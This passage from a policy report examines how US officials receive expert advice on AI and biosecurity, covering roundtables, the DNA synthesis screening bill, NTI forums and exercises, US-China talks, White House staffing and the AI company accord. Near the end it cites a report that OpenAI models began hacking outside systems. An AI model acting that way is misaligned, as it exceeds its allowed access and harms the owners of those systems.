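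- **Links with companies.** Agencies would get access to models and reports of incidents, with protection for commercial and security secrets. FAS's example is Anthropic's work on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration.
- **Links with other governments.** Countries would share test results and warnings.
- **Rules for government's own use of AI.** Officials would use the tools enough to learn their strengths and weaknesses, within set limits.

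Most of what FAS proposes is ordinary government capacity. The part closest to translation is its call, under a separate heading, for methods to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk. Officials badly need such methods, but Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too limited for those estimates.

FAS also warns against "dashboard theater", in which a government tracks indicators but doesn't act on them. The briefing book recommends tying indicators to decision points. The strictest version is a trigger-action rule, an advance agreement to respond in a specified way to a specified observation. But *Converging Risks* lists as open questions which indicators should trigger action, where in government the new capacity should sit and what authority it needs. Officials will have to answer these questions before they can act on the advice.

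### The five questions applied to synthesis screening

Both publications offer policymakers five questions to ask anyone proposing a policy. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill on synthesis screening, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is a good bill to test them on. It would require the commerce secretary to write rules for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA. Senators introduced it on January 29, 2026, and referred it to the commerce committee.

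The executive branch has since acted on its own, issuing the long-delayed national screening policy on November 5, 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days.

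The questions below are shortened from the briefing book, and the answers apply them to the bill.

1. *Who or what is the relevant actor?* People who buy DNA, with or without help from AI. The case for the bill does not require AI ever to act alone. Screening would do less about a state that can make its own DNA.
2. *What evidence are you relying on?* Partly precedent. Chaudhry's paper mentions researchers who recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA in 2017 for about $100,000. This shows that skilled scientists can build a virus that way, but not how many attackers would try or succeed.
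3. *What kind of risk worries you most?* Deliberate misuse. Screening would do little about an accident in a laboratory that had every right to its DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch.
4. *What evidence would change your mind?* Proof that buyers could easily evade the checks. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that the November policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, and Stephenson warned that AI might design harmful sequences unlike any on screening lists. Supervised tests with harmless stand-ins could show how serious these gaps are.
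5. *Will that evidence arrive before the policy window closes?* Some of it will. By about October 2027, when the federal policy is due to be fully in force, officials should know a good deal about its costs. Evidence that screening deters attackers may never arrive. The bill itself has much less time, because it expires with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

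The answers support the bill, mainly because regulators could tighten or relax its rules as they learned more but could not undo an attack. People in any of the three camps could accept that reasoning.

However, none of the five questions covers who has the power to act, what a measure would cost or who would oppose it, so an expert who prepared only for those questions could leave a senator's office without discussing any of this. For screening, who has the power to act may matter most, because it is up to Congress to cover researchers without federal money, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. Money matters too. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the federal standards agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funds to do it.

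### What a hearing can do that a roundtable cannot

On December 17, 2025, six months after the roundtable, a House subcommittee held a public hearing on the same subject. *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Pallone, 2025), by the senior Democrat on the full committee, was mostly about health insurance, vaccines and cuts to research. Pallone asked why Republicans would examine "hypothetical future threats from AI" but not a current measles outbreak. His argument about priorities was serious, since vaccines and public health agencies would matter in any epidemic, but it left the AI experts in the middle of a party dispute.

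At the same hearing, Representative Russ Fulcher asked which parts of the president's May 2025 order would do most to stop biological threats, and what else Congress should do. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that Congress could make screening mandatory nationwide and could ask the White House science office about its overdue policy on dangerous research, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. The hearing put this exchange on record, which the roundtable's format could not have done, so reporters and opponents could check later whether Fulcher acted on the suggestions.

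A roundtable suits an earlier stage, when people are still working out what they disagree about. Participants can read the same papers first, and officials can ask basic questions without being quoted. FAS also acted somewhat like Pielke's honest broker by offering five policy options instead of one recommendation. But it listed no costs for them, and all five called for doing more. A full range would have included waiting for better evidence, which ITIF had openly recommended.

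### The funder's influence and the search for results

FLI had a well-known position before the project began. Its president, Max Tegmark, wrote in the 2024 grant announcement that the power of AI systems "continues to grow unchecked". FAS states that its reports give the authors' views and not necessarily the funder's. However, an FLI employee wrote the first of the three papers that participants read, and a funder can influence a discussion by helping to choose its subjects, even if it doesn't influence the conclusions directly. *Converging Risks* examines global risk mainly through the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views, and gives less attention to the "mirage" view, which is the least favourable to FLI's case.

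There is also evidence that the roundtable was independent of its funder. Chaudhry's paper reported the reassuring results from RAND and OpenAI and advised policymakers to avoid both complacency and hyperbole. The final report sets out the sceptics' case in some detail and does not recommend a pause. A second funder with opposing interests would have protected that independence better, as at the Health Effects Institute, which the car industry and the environmental regulator both fund.

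The project gave FAS access to legislators. FAS announced an afternoon forum on Capitol Hill for May 20, 2026, with Representatives Don Bacon and Rich McCormick among the speakers (Federation of American Scientists, *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum*, 2026). The forum was to follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. A gala for more than 200 guests that evening honoured Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who had both questioned Amodei in 2023. Giving awards may help an organisation gain access to the winners, but it also makes criticising them harder.

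No public record connects the roundtable to a law or an official decision. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published its advice to strengthen screening in the same month that Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill, but that timing doesn't prove influence, and the president had ordered a new screening framework before the roundtable took place. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to security concerns in both parties, support from industry and biosecurity incidents. The roundtable may still have helped an aide understand the bill or find an expert to call, but its anonymity rules would make that hard to discover. Looking back on the project, an FAS staff member called the final report its most important product and did not claim that the project had changed a policy.

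## Standing dialogues and tabletop exercises

A single briefing goes out of date, and the people who heard it may never find out. Officials who learned in January 2024 that chatbots added little to biological risk had no follow-up meeting about the next year's chatbots. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Amodei had little chance to correct Blumenthal's picture of AI acting alone. A group that keeps meeting can go back and correct such mistakes. Its members can also agree on what their terms mean and learn whose judgement to trust, which is harder when they work for rival companies or governments.

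Diplomats call unofficial talks Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity, and Track 2 when no officials attend. Some organisers also run tabletop exercises, in which participants make decisions in an invented crisis.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up its forum on AI and biology, or "AIxBio", after one of its reports recommended it. The first meeting, held online in April 2024, drew more than 25 people, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NTI, participants complained that there was no global platform for sharing good practice, and they wanted to include countries without advanced AI because, as one put it, "the risks will come for free".

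Working groups do the technical work and pass it to the full Forum. The first two met in the autumn of 2024 and together included more than 50 experts. Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported that the group on biological design tools discussed a standard for recording how someone had used a tool, to help DNA sellers judge customers' intentions. The group also wanted screening to check what a protein might do, as well as whether its sequence resembles a known threat. A group that meets regularly can spend months on proposals like these, which few officials could absorb in a half-hour briefing.

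A newer group works on vocabulary. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, an organisation based in China and Singapore, and its members test AI systems in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI said at the launch that they plan to agree on shared terms and on a minimum set of facts to report with every test result, so that nobody mistakes a difference in test design for a difference between models. An overview from NTI (2026) separates four things a test might examine: the underlying model, a complete system built around it, the system's safeguards, and how much better people perform with its help. It adds that none of these tests directly measures biological risk, a warning that would have helped policy readers when the first uplift studies came out. The reporting rules will be voluntary, and the work is at an early stage.

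The Forum's most public product is NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from July 2025, which more than 35 experts had signed by its launch. The signatories include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, an Anthropic employee, several Chinese scientists and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They agreed that AI could make attacks easier and more harmful, and could weaken defences such as synthesis screening. They thought a sophisticated attacker might, within a few years, be able to use AI to make something worse than any natural pathogen, although they called the timing uncertain.

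Officials benefit from knowing that such different people describe the danger in the same way. But in the statement, the signatories ask governments, companies and scientists only to "work together" on rules and safeguards, which gives a minister no specific proposal to accept or refuse. NTI made more specific requests under its own name in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, funders to consider biosecurity when awarding grants, and governments to spread good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. The signatories might well have found these requests harder to agree on.

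The Forum's links to governments are loose. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes policymakers as members, but none of the 19 members who chose to be named is listed with a ministry or legislature. The closest is a scientist at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. Officials don't have to respond to the Forum, and they can't close it or control its agenda as they can with the NSABB.

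### A fictional pandemic in Munich

NTI has run five tabletop exercises with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The 2020 exercise dealt partly with deterring states from developing biological weapons. The fourth, in 2022, brought 19 leaders and experts together online. The fifth, in February 2025, was about AI, and *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

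The 14 participants included professors, think-tank fellows, two people from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and experts from Tsinghua University and Concordia AI. Several had been senior officials earlier in their careers. Only one, the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, was listed with a government post, and nobody came from a company that develops frontier models. The exercise had three stages, or "moves", with simulated news reports to set the scene:

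1. **July 15, 2026.** An unusual virus appears in several cities of a fictional country, Ankovia, at the same time. It has killed 821 people, spread to 13 countries and shows signs of engineering. Participants discussed what biological design tools are and how little prevents their misuse.
2. **August 12, 2026.** Deaths approach 10,000. Investigators identify the attackers as KILL-9, an apocalyptic group with money and trained virologists. It had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy DNA and equipment, and had used AI design tools. AI is also speeding up work on a vaccine. Participants discussed the tools' risks and benefits.
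3. **August 14, 2027.** A vaccine is reaching the public, but more than 60 million people have died. Participants became members of an international commission of inquiry and had to recommend ways to prevent another attack.

Participants made all their decisions in the third move, when they judged six measures by how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much useful science it might hold back. They could adopt a measure, reject it or ask for more study. They did not have to decide whether to close a border or who should get the vaccine first.

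| Measure | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access: checking who users are before they can use powerful design tools | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to slow science if done well |
| Incentives, such as making biosecurity a condition of grants | Supported, especially at national level |
| Screening built into the tools | Valuable but immature; one participant said current versions "aren't very good" |
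| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but unlikely to stop a determined attacker |
| Punishments and sanctions | Sharply divided, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Controls on the data used to train models | The least support: hard to carry out and possibly harmful to research |

This is more useful to an official than a general warning because it ranks the options and gives reasons. KILL-9 was also a better choice of villain than the lone amateur in earlier warnings. But the organisers wrote the list of measures and left out synthesis screening, even though KILL-9 had bought DNA under false pretences. Participants themselves brought up DNA synthesis as a crucial point for stopping an attacker.

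Participants called the scenario realistic, though several assumed that such an attack was unlikely. They disagreed about how much AI would help an attacker. Some thought that physical materials and tacit knowledge would remain serious obstacles, and one argued that states need AI less because they already employ experts. No participant supported a "wait and see" approach. ITIF had publicly argued for something close to that a year earlier, so the unanimity probably reflects who was invited more than the range of expert opinion.

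Participants also wanted an international forum on these risks, but not another formal treaty body. Severance and colleagues then recommended more support for such platforms and gave NTI's own Forum as an example. They state that the recommendations are theirs and do not necessarily reflect participants' views, but officials should still notice that NTI also hosted the exercise.

The scenario's death toll of 60,206,021 also needs a caveat. It comes from an epidemic model that assumed, among other things, that measures such as masks and distancing would cut transmission by 40% from day 30. Small changes to such an assumption can change the total enormously. Participants may remember the 60 million deaths, but the figure is a model's output for an attack that the organisers had already decided would succeed.

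### What experts asked for in Paris

On February 11, 2025, NTI and RAND held a workshop alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to RAND, about 25 experts from governments, companies and research institutes filled in questionnaires beforehand and then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to work together.

The participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. This contrasts with the fictional pandemic NTI staged in Munich the same month, but the two approaches may suit different stages. A story can persuade a minister that a subject deserves attention, and an indicator can then help the minister's staff notice when something has changed. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) report in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* that participants favoured "if–then" thresholds,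 a kind of trigger-action rule discussed in the next section, because governments could act in time without first calculating the whole risk.

Participants also asked for clear communication suited to each audience. Suppose that beginners using a new model complete one laboratory task twice as often as beginners without it. Another developer will want to know the model's version and settings. A health minister needs to know whether the task matters in a real attack, what remains difficult and which measures could help. A legislator may mostly want to know whether existing law allows those measures. All three should get the same finding and statement of uncertainty, so that they don't later discover that the experts told them different things.

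RAND published its account in September, more than seven months after the workshop. There was a similar delay after the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. A standing group could at least tell its own members about new results sooner.

### Talks with Chinese and other experts

INHR, a non-profit with a Geneva branch, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, host a dialogue among people from the United States, China and 11 other countries, including Russia and India. The participants, who include retired generals, diplomats and business people, mainly discuss the safety of military AI. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, the United States, Geneva and Shanghai, and online. Members took part as individuals, so they could discuss an idea without committing their governments to it.

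INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 recommendations. Many only ask governments to "consider" or "explore" something, which is probably the price of getting Chinese and American organisations to endorse one text. The more definite ones include these:

- Governments should set up screening for synthetic DNA and RNA that covers sellers, customers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines.
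- Each government should name an institution as its technical contact for other governments on AI and biology.
- Tests of AI models should not go as far as making a genuinely dangerous biological agent to prove a point. Testers should use safe substitutes.
- Countries should consider a way to give members of the Biological Weapons Convention scientific advice on AI and other new technologies.

The text ends with a glossary, which says that many terms in the field have no globally agreed definition. It starts from the usual meanings of biosafety and biosecurity, then extends both to AI, so that an AI system's false statements become a biosafety matter and the theft of a trained model can be a biosecurity matter. Defining the two terms is worthwhile in a dialogue with Chinese experts, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. But an official who has just learned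 the usual meanings may find the wider ones confusing.

Fifteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including centres at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University. CNAS helped draft them but, as a matter of policy, does not endorse such documents. According to the text, not every participant necessarily agrees with it.

### The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in 2026, in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and outside experts tried to get AI and biology onto the agenda. Before the Beijing meeting, Wormuth, NTI's chief executive, argued that the two countries could cooperate to reduce nuclear and biological risks. Analysts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* said both leaders worried about AI-designed bioweapons, and policy experts suggested a hotline for AI emergencies.

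In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith drew on a March workshop at the Center for Global Security Research to make two proposals of his own. He proposed that the United States build an intelligence capability to watch for dangerous work with open-source AI models, and be willing to exchange information with China. He also proposed that it seek common standards, including with China, for screening the private development of harmful agents.

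These ideas are politically risky, since an American official who shares intelligence with Beijing will have to defend the decision. NTI has some evidence that voters would be sympathetic. In a YouGov poll it commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80% of registered voters said that working with China on catastrophic threats, including AI and bioterrorism, served US national security. But it is easier to support cooperation in general than the sharing of a specific piece of intelligence.

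As the September summit began, NTI's Nathan Paxton warned in *Trump-Xi Summit* that talk of American AI supremacy could make China more suspicious of US intentions in biology. Each side might then mistake the other's defensive work for a threat. If he is right, regular contact between the two governments could reduce the danger even without new rules.

The leaders did set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The sentences announcing both measures, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention biology.

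The White House called its dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve that word for systems far beyond human ability, so a specialist could wrongly conclude that the talks exclude today's chatbots and design tools.

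David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit made no progress on regulating AI, while analysts cited by CBS News saw value in working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. In mid-November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what the response to an alert would be. The contact points that the INHR/CNAS group recommended would help with staffing. For a biological incident, the person answering would also need to know whom to call in the health ministry.

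### Guest lists, drama and results

The same people turn up in many of these dialogues. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience both belong to NTI's Forum, signed its statement and took part in the Munich exercise. Concordia AI also endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations. Some overlap is desirable because repeated contact builds trust. But an official who receives three similar documents could mistake them for three independent judgements, as readers did with papers that relied on RAND's 2024 study.

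The INHR/CNAS dialogue is open to more countries, and NTI invites people to sign its statement or join its newest working group. These open invitations do little to bring in sceptics, who are unlikely to volunteer for a group that has already published a warning. Organisers would have to approach some sceptics directly and let them help write the scenario.

The organisers have disclosed more dissent than their critics might expect. Severance and colleagues reported the split over punishments and the doubts about codes of conduct, and both NTI and INHR/CNAS warn readers against assuming that everyone agreed. But the Munich report mostly uses words like "several" and "most" instead of numbers. With 14 participants and six measures, the organisers could have published a count. Officials learned far more from the NSABB's published vote on the bird flu papers than they would have from "participants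 were divided".

Severance defends the use of drama but rejects scare tactics. She argues that people absorb information better from a story, that experts at the table can answer technical questions at once, and that simulated newscasts motivate participants to prevent such events. Her argument about learning is plausible, but the one about motivation is weaker, because a vivid scenario feels equally real whether or not it is likely. Some evidence suggests that the drama in Munich did not overwhelm participants' judgement. After a scenario with 60 million fictional deaths, most still recommended rejecting data controls or exploring them only in very limited contexts, and they insisted on protecting useful research. A second scenario in which the attackers fail, as most real groups have, would be a fairer test.

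The weakest part of these events is how their effects are measured. The organisers have published what participants concluded, but no comparison of what they understood before and after, and no record of what they did later. Participants in RAND's Paris workshop had already filled in questionnaires beforehand, and asking them the same questions that evening and again six months later would have taken little extra effort.

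Through its work with industry and funders, NTI helped develop free software that DNA sellers can use to screen orders and launched a compact under which research funders promise to consider biosecurity before awarding grants. An outsider could check how many sellers use the software and how many risky projects the funders have changed or turned down.

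## The White House biosecurity staff: built, cut and partly restored

Someone in government has to decide which warnings from outside experts a president hears. In the White House, a small group of biosecurity specialists has mostly done this. Some worked for the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and security policy, and others for a separate pandemic office. The group had as many as 30 people at the end of the Biden administration. At times under President Trump, according to former officials, nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

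### What in-house specialists do

Much of the staff's work is judging which reports matter, because a national security adviser can't read every one about a sick farmer or a worrying AI test. Specialists often have to decide within hours and with incomplete information.

Specialists also work out how the president could respond to technical news. If a company reports that its new model helps beginners grow cells, for example, they have to determine which department could act, what the law allows, what a response would cost and what might happen if the president did nothing. No single federal agency is responsible for biosecurity, so specialists also coordinate the many agencies that share the work. In *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a summer 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a former official said the point of having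 technocrats is to advise leaders on "the nuanced tradeoffs" between options.

White House biosecurity staff can also tell outside experts what the government is able to decide. The day after the White House released its 2022 biodefence strategy, Raj Panjabi, then its top biosecurity official, spent an hour discussing it at CSIS, a think tank (*A Fireside Chat with Dr. Raj Panjabi on the National Biodefense Strategy*). Such a conversation would be more useful to experts before a decision, but staff are least free to talk then.

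These specialists answer only to the president, so they are not a boundary organisation in Guston's sense. They can see secret intelligence and know what the president might accept. But outsiders cannot check their advice, and a president can dismiss them without giving a reason.

### Bird flu in a Cambodian village

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) is a rare inside account of this work. In 2023 the Situation Room, the White House's crisis centre, told Panjabi that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

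Panjabi told him to wait. Before the alert came, officials had agreed to define an emergency as sustained transmission from person to person. Panjabi's team worked with health officials to get data from emergency rooms near the village and compared them with data from earlier years. Cases were no higher than expected, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president and promised to report back if that changed.

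The rule worked because officials had already chosen the sign to look for, had some way to check for it and knew what would happen if they found it. The adviser could also ask someone who could interpret the data. Panjabi argues that the rule kept officials from dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one.

He wrote this three years later, about a case that turned out well, so we can't tell from it how often such rules succeed. The rule also risked a late response, because emergency rooms would notice sustained transmission only after a fair number of people had fallen ill. If an outbreak doubled every four days, a week's delay would leave more than three times as many cases. Officials accepted that risk to avoid rushing to the president over every infected family. That was a political judgement as much as a scientific one, and it was probably easier to make calmly beforehand than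 on the night.

### Three triggers for AI and biology

Panjabi wants officials to write trigger-action rules for AI too. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed dangerous thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but says no action followed because nobody had decided beforehand what to do. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Experts use "threshold" loosely, so she and Gates may agree on the facts but have different thresholds in mind.

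The table lists the three developments Panjabi is watching for and the measure he pairs with each. The last two columns show whether anyone could observe these developments.

| Trigger | Paired measure | Who might see it first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators probe models before release | Evaluators running a trial, or the AI company | The company sees the conversation but not the laboratory |
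| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools | The DNA seller or the laboratory | An order doesn't normally show whether AI designed the sequence |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA sellers, makers of benchtop synthesis machines and "cloud" laboratories, which customers operate remotely | Researchers running laboratory trials | Good trials are slow and large |

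The trigger about untrained people needs a numerical threshold. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a few novices with AI completed the core tasks, and about as many did so without it. That result meets the trigger if any novice who succeeds with AI counts, but not if AI must have made the difference. Evidence from outside trials is patchier. One of the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September involved a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. The company could ban the account, but its records would not show what the researcher did in the laboratory, and the trigger concerns novices, not researchers.

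A DNA seller could act faster because it can hold a suspicious order, but only if it recognises the danger. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening missed, then patched the gaps. A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the tool behind a design, would help only if the tool's maker added one. Someone running an open-source tool on their own computer might be able to remove it.

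Waiting for proof that AI has replaced hands-on experience would probably mean acting late. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled novices' success rate, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. That is roughly four times as many as their trial had. Officials could reasonably take an inexpensive precaution on weaker evidence.

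A more basic problem is that two of the paired measures, independent testing and watermarking, detect the trigger, so governments need them in place beforehand. Wider screening is a response to the trigger, but it takes months to introduce. None of the three pairings specifies what an official should do the day after the trigger, as the Cambodian rule did.

As an invented example, a fuller rule might require testers to inform the national security adviser within 48 hours if at least a third of novices using a model complete a named set of harmless laboratory tasks, and at least twice as many succeed as in a group without it. The developer would then limit the model's help with advanced biology to vetted users until officials had reviewed the result. Experts could argue about every number before an emergency. Developers would also have to agree to the rule in advance, since the US arrangement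 with them is voluntary.

An official who checks only the two triggers that concern skill might wrongly conclude that nothing is happening, because a state laboratory with trained staff could make good use of AI without setting off either one.

### A team built after one epidemic and cut before another

The White House has broken up this kind of team before. It had no coordinator in place when the 2014 Ebola epidemic began, and afterwards, in autumn 2016, it created an NSC directorate for global health security and biological threats, according to CSIS. In May 2018 Tim Ziemer, the NSC official in charge of global health security, left in a reorganisation on the same day that the World Health Organization announced a new Ebola outbreak. The Scientist quoted Beth Cameron, who had held a similar post under President Obama, as saying it was unclear who at the White House would now be in charge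 during a pandemic.

Congress tried to end this cycle in 2022 by passing a law that created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, with a director appointed by the president and up to 25 staff, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023). AABB (2023), a blood-transfusion association, reported that the office opened in 2023 and took over from the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams. Its director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, had run biodefence at the NSC. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, so the figure of 30 presumably includes specialists elsewhere in the White House.

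The office lost its staff despite its legal mandate. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*, infectious disease experts were relieved to hear in early 2025 that Gerald Parker, the former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, would lead it. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, told CBS News that Parker was "a very good" choice. But Think Global Health reported that the office had had no director since the inauguration. Parker resigned that July. The White House removed the office's remaining staff and closed the NSC's health security unit. Reorganisations also broke up the teams that dealt with biological threats in the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security.

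Former officials described the replacements to the Washington Post as a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not address the newspaper's questions about staffing. CGSR (2026), a workshop report from a national laboratory, supports their general account, also describing the central coordinating function at the White House as having stood down.

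The White House revived the pandemic office in 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists its director as Sara Brenner, a public health physician. She was previously acting head of the Food and Drug Administration and became a counsellor to the health secretary in 2026, according to ASTHO's *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026). The office had two people by late July, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). One was a biosecurity specialist. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former White House official said nobody can run such an office "as an army of one". The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) has requested records of the office's planning and its director's work.

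### What the cuts changed, and the administration's account

It is hard to show what difference the cuts made. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the government funded its response to the 2026 outbreak at least as fast as in earlier ones. KFF could not tell what effect the changes in leadership and organisation would have. Ebola is also a familiar disease with an established response, so the outbreak is a weak test of whether officials would understand a new kind of threat from AI.

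A shortage of specialists may have contributed to the long delays in the research policy and the DNA screening rules. But more staff might not have settled the arguments over secrecy and agencies' powers that Nickels described.

A White House official told the Washington Post that the administration was strengthening a Biden-era screening policy, which the official described as inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it. The official called the commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing" and said policy work had been under way for over a year, citing the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The new screening policy, issued that November, supports part of this account. One of the former officials worried instead that policies made without experts would not last.

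Biology has not always been prominent in the administration's thinking about AI. According to the Washington Post, the administration became more willing to oversee unreleased models in spring 2026, after new models proved able to break into computer networks. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published by the White House in June, emphasises cyberattacks and partnership with companies. By late summer, the administration's cybersecurity office was reportedly starting a biological initiative with a senior health official.

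### OpenAI as the government's explainer

Meanwhile, AI companies have done much of the explaining to officials. In the summer of 2025, as its models approached the company's "High" capability level in biology, OpenAI briefed the administration and invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how AI could help with biological defence. In 2026 it held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to a person familiar with the meetings. The company also wants to give officials Rosalind, a version of its GPT model for biological defence.

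Officials should want these briefings because OpenAI knows how its unreleased models perform, what users ask its models and how often its safeguards fail. Nobody outside the company can know all of that. No public record shows what OpenAI told officials, so there is no evidence that it misled them.

But a company that is the main source of information about its own product's risks also chooses what to compare the product with and which subjects to leave out. OpenAI both describes the danger and supplies a tool for countering it, so officials may hear less about measures that no AI company sells, such as better ventilation or laboratory inspections. In July 2026 OpenAI also said its tests of leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, suggested that they lacked protections like its own. That may well be true, but the finding favors OpenAI, and an official would want someone else to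 repeat the tests.

Executives may not pass on their own employees' doubts either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings concerned security, not biology, but executives briefing officials on biological risks could leave out employees' doubts in much the same way.

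In-house specialists are especially valuable when a company briefs the White House. They can ask for the full results instead of the slides, call a rival company or a virologist the same afternoon, and remember what the company predicted a year earlier. A two-person pandemic office that also handles Ebola and measles will struggle to do that. A cheaper safeguard would be to invite an independent evaluator to every company briefing and ask the company to leave its forecasts in writing.

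### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do, including in biosecurity and chemistry. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should assess it independently, and a board committee should receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

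The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. External audits could still help if the auditors know some biology, because they might notice when a company's tests leave out an important kind of misuse.

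Panjabi objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The reports also go to a company's own board, which is no substitute for telling the government. A pact among six large AI firms also does not bind DNA sellers or the academic laboratories that release many biological design tools. The regular meetings might be the most useful part if the companies used them to agree on what should trigger action, with government biologists present.

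Trump also said he was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety. On October 5 he gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton has access to intelligence on foreign weapons programmes that few AI advisers could see. But his new job covers technology and economic policy broadly, and his intelligence office is among those that lost their biological threat teams.

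### The President's science council

The president can also seek advice from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of prominent outsiders he appoints. Trump set up the current council by executive order. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes its role as advising him and recommending ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. The council can consider biosecurity as part of that role but is not required to.

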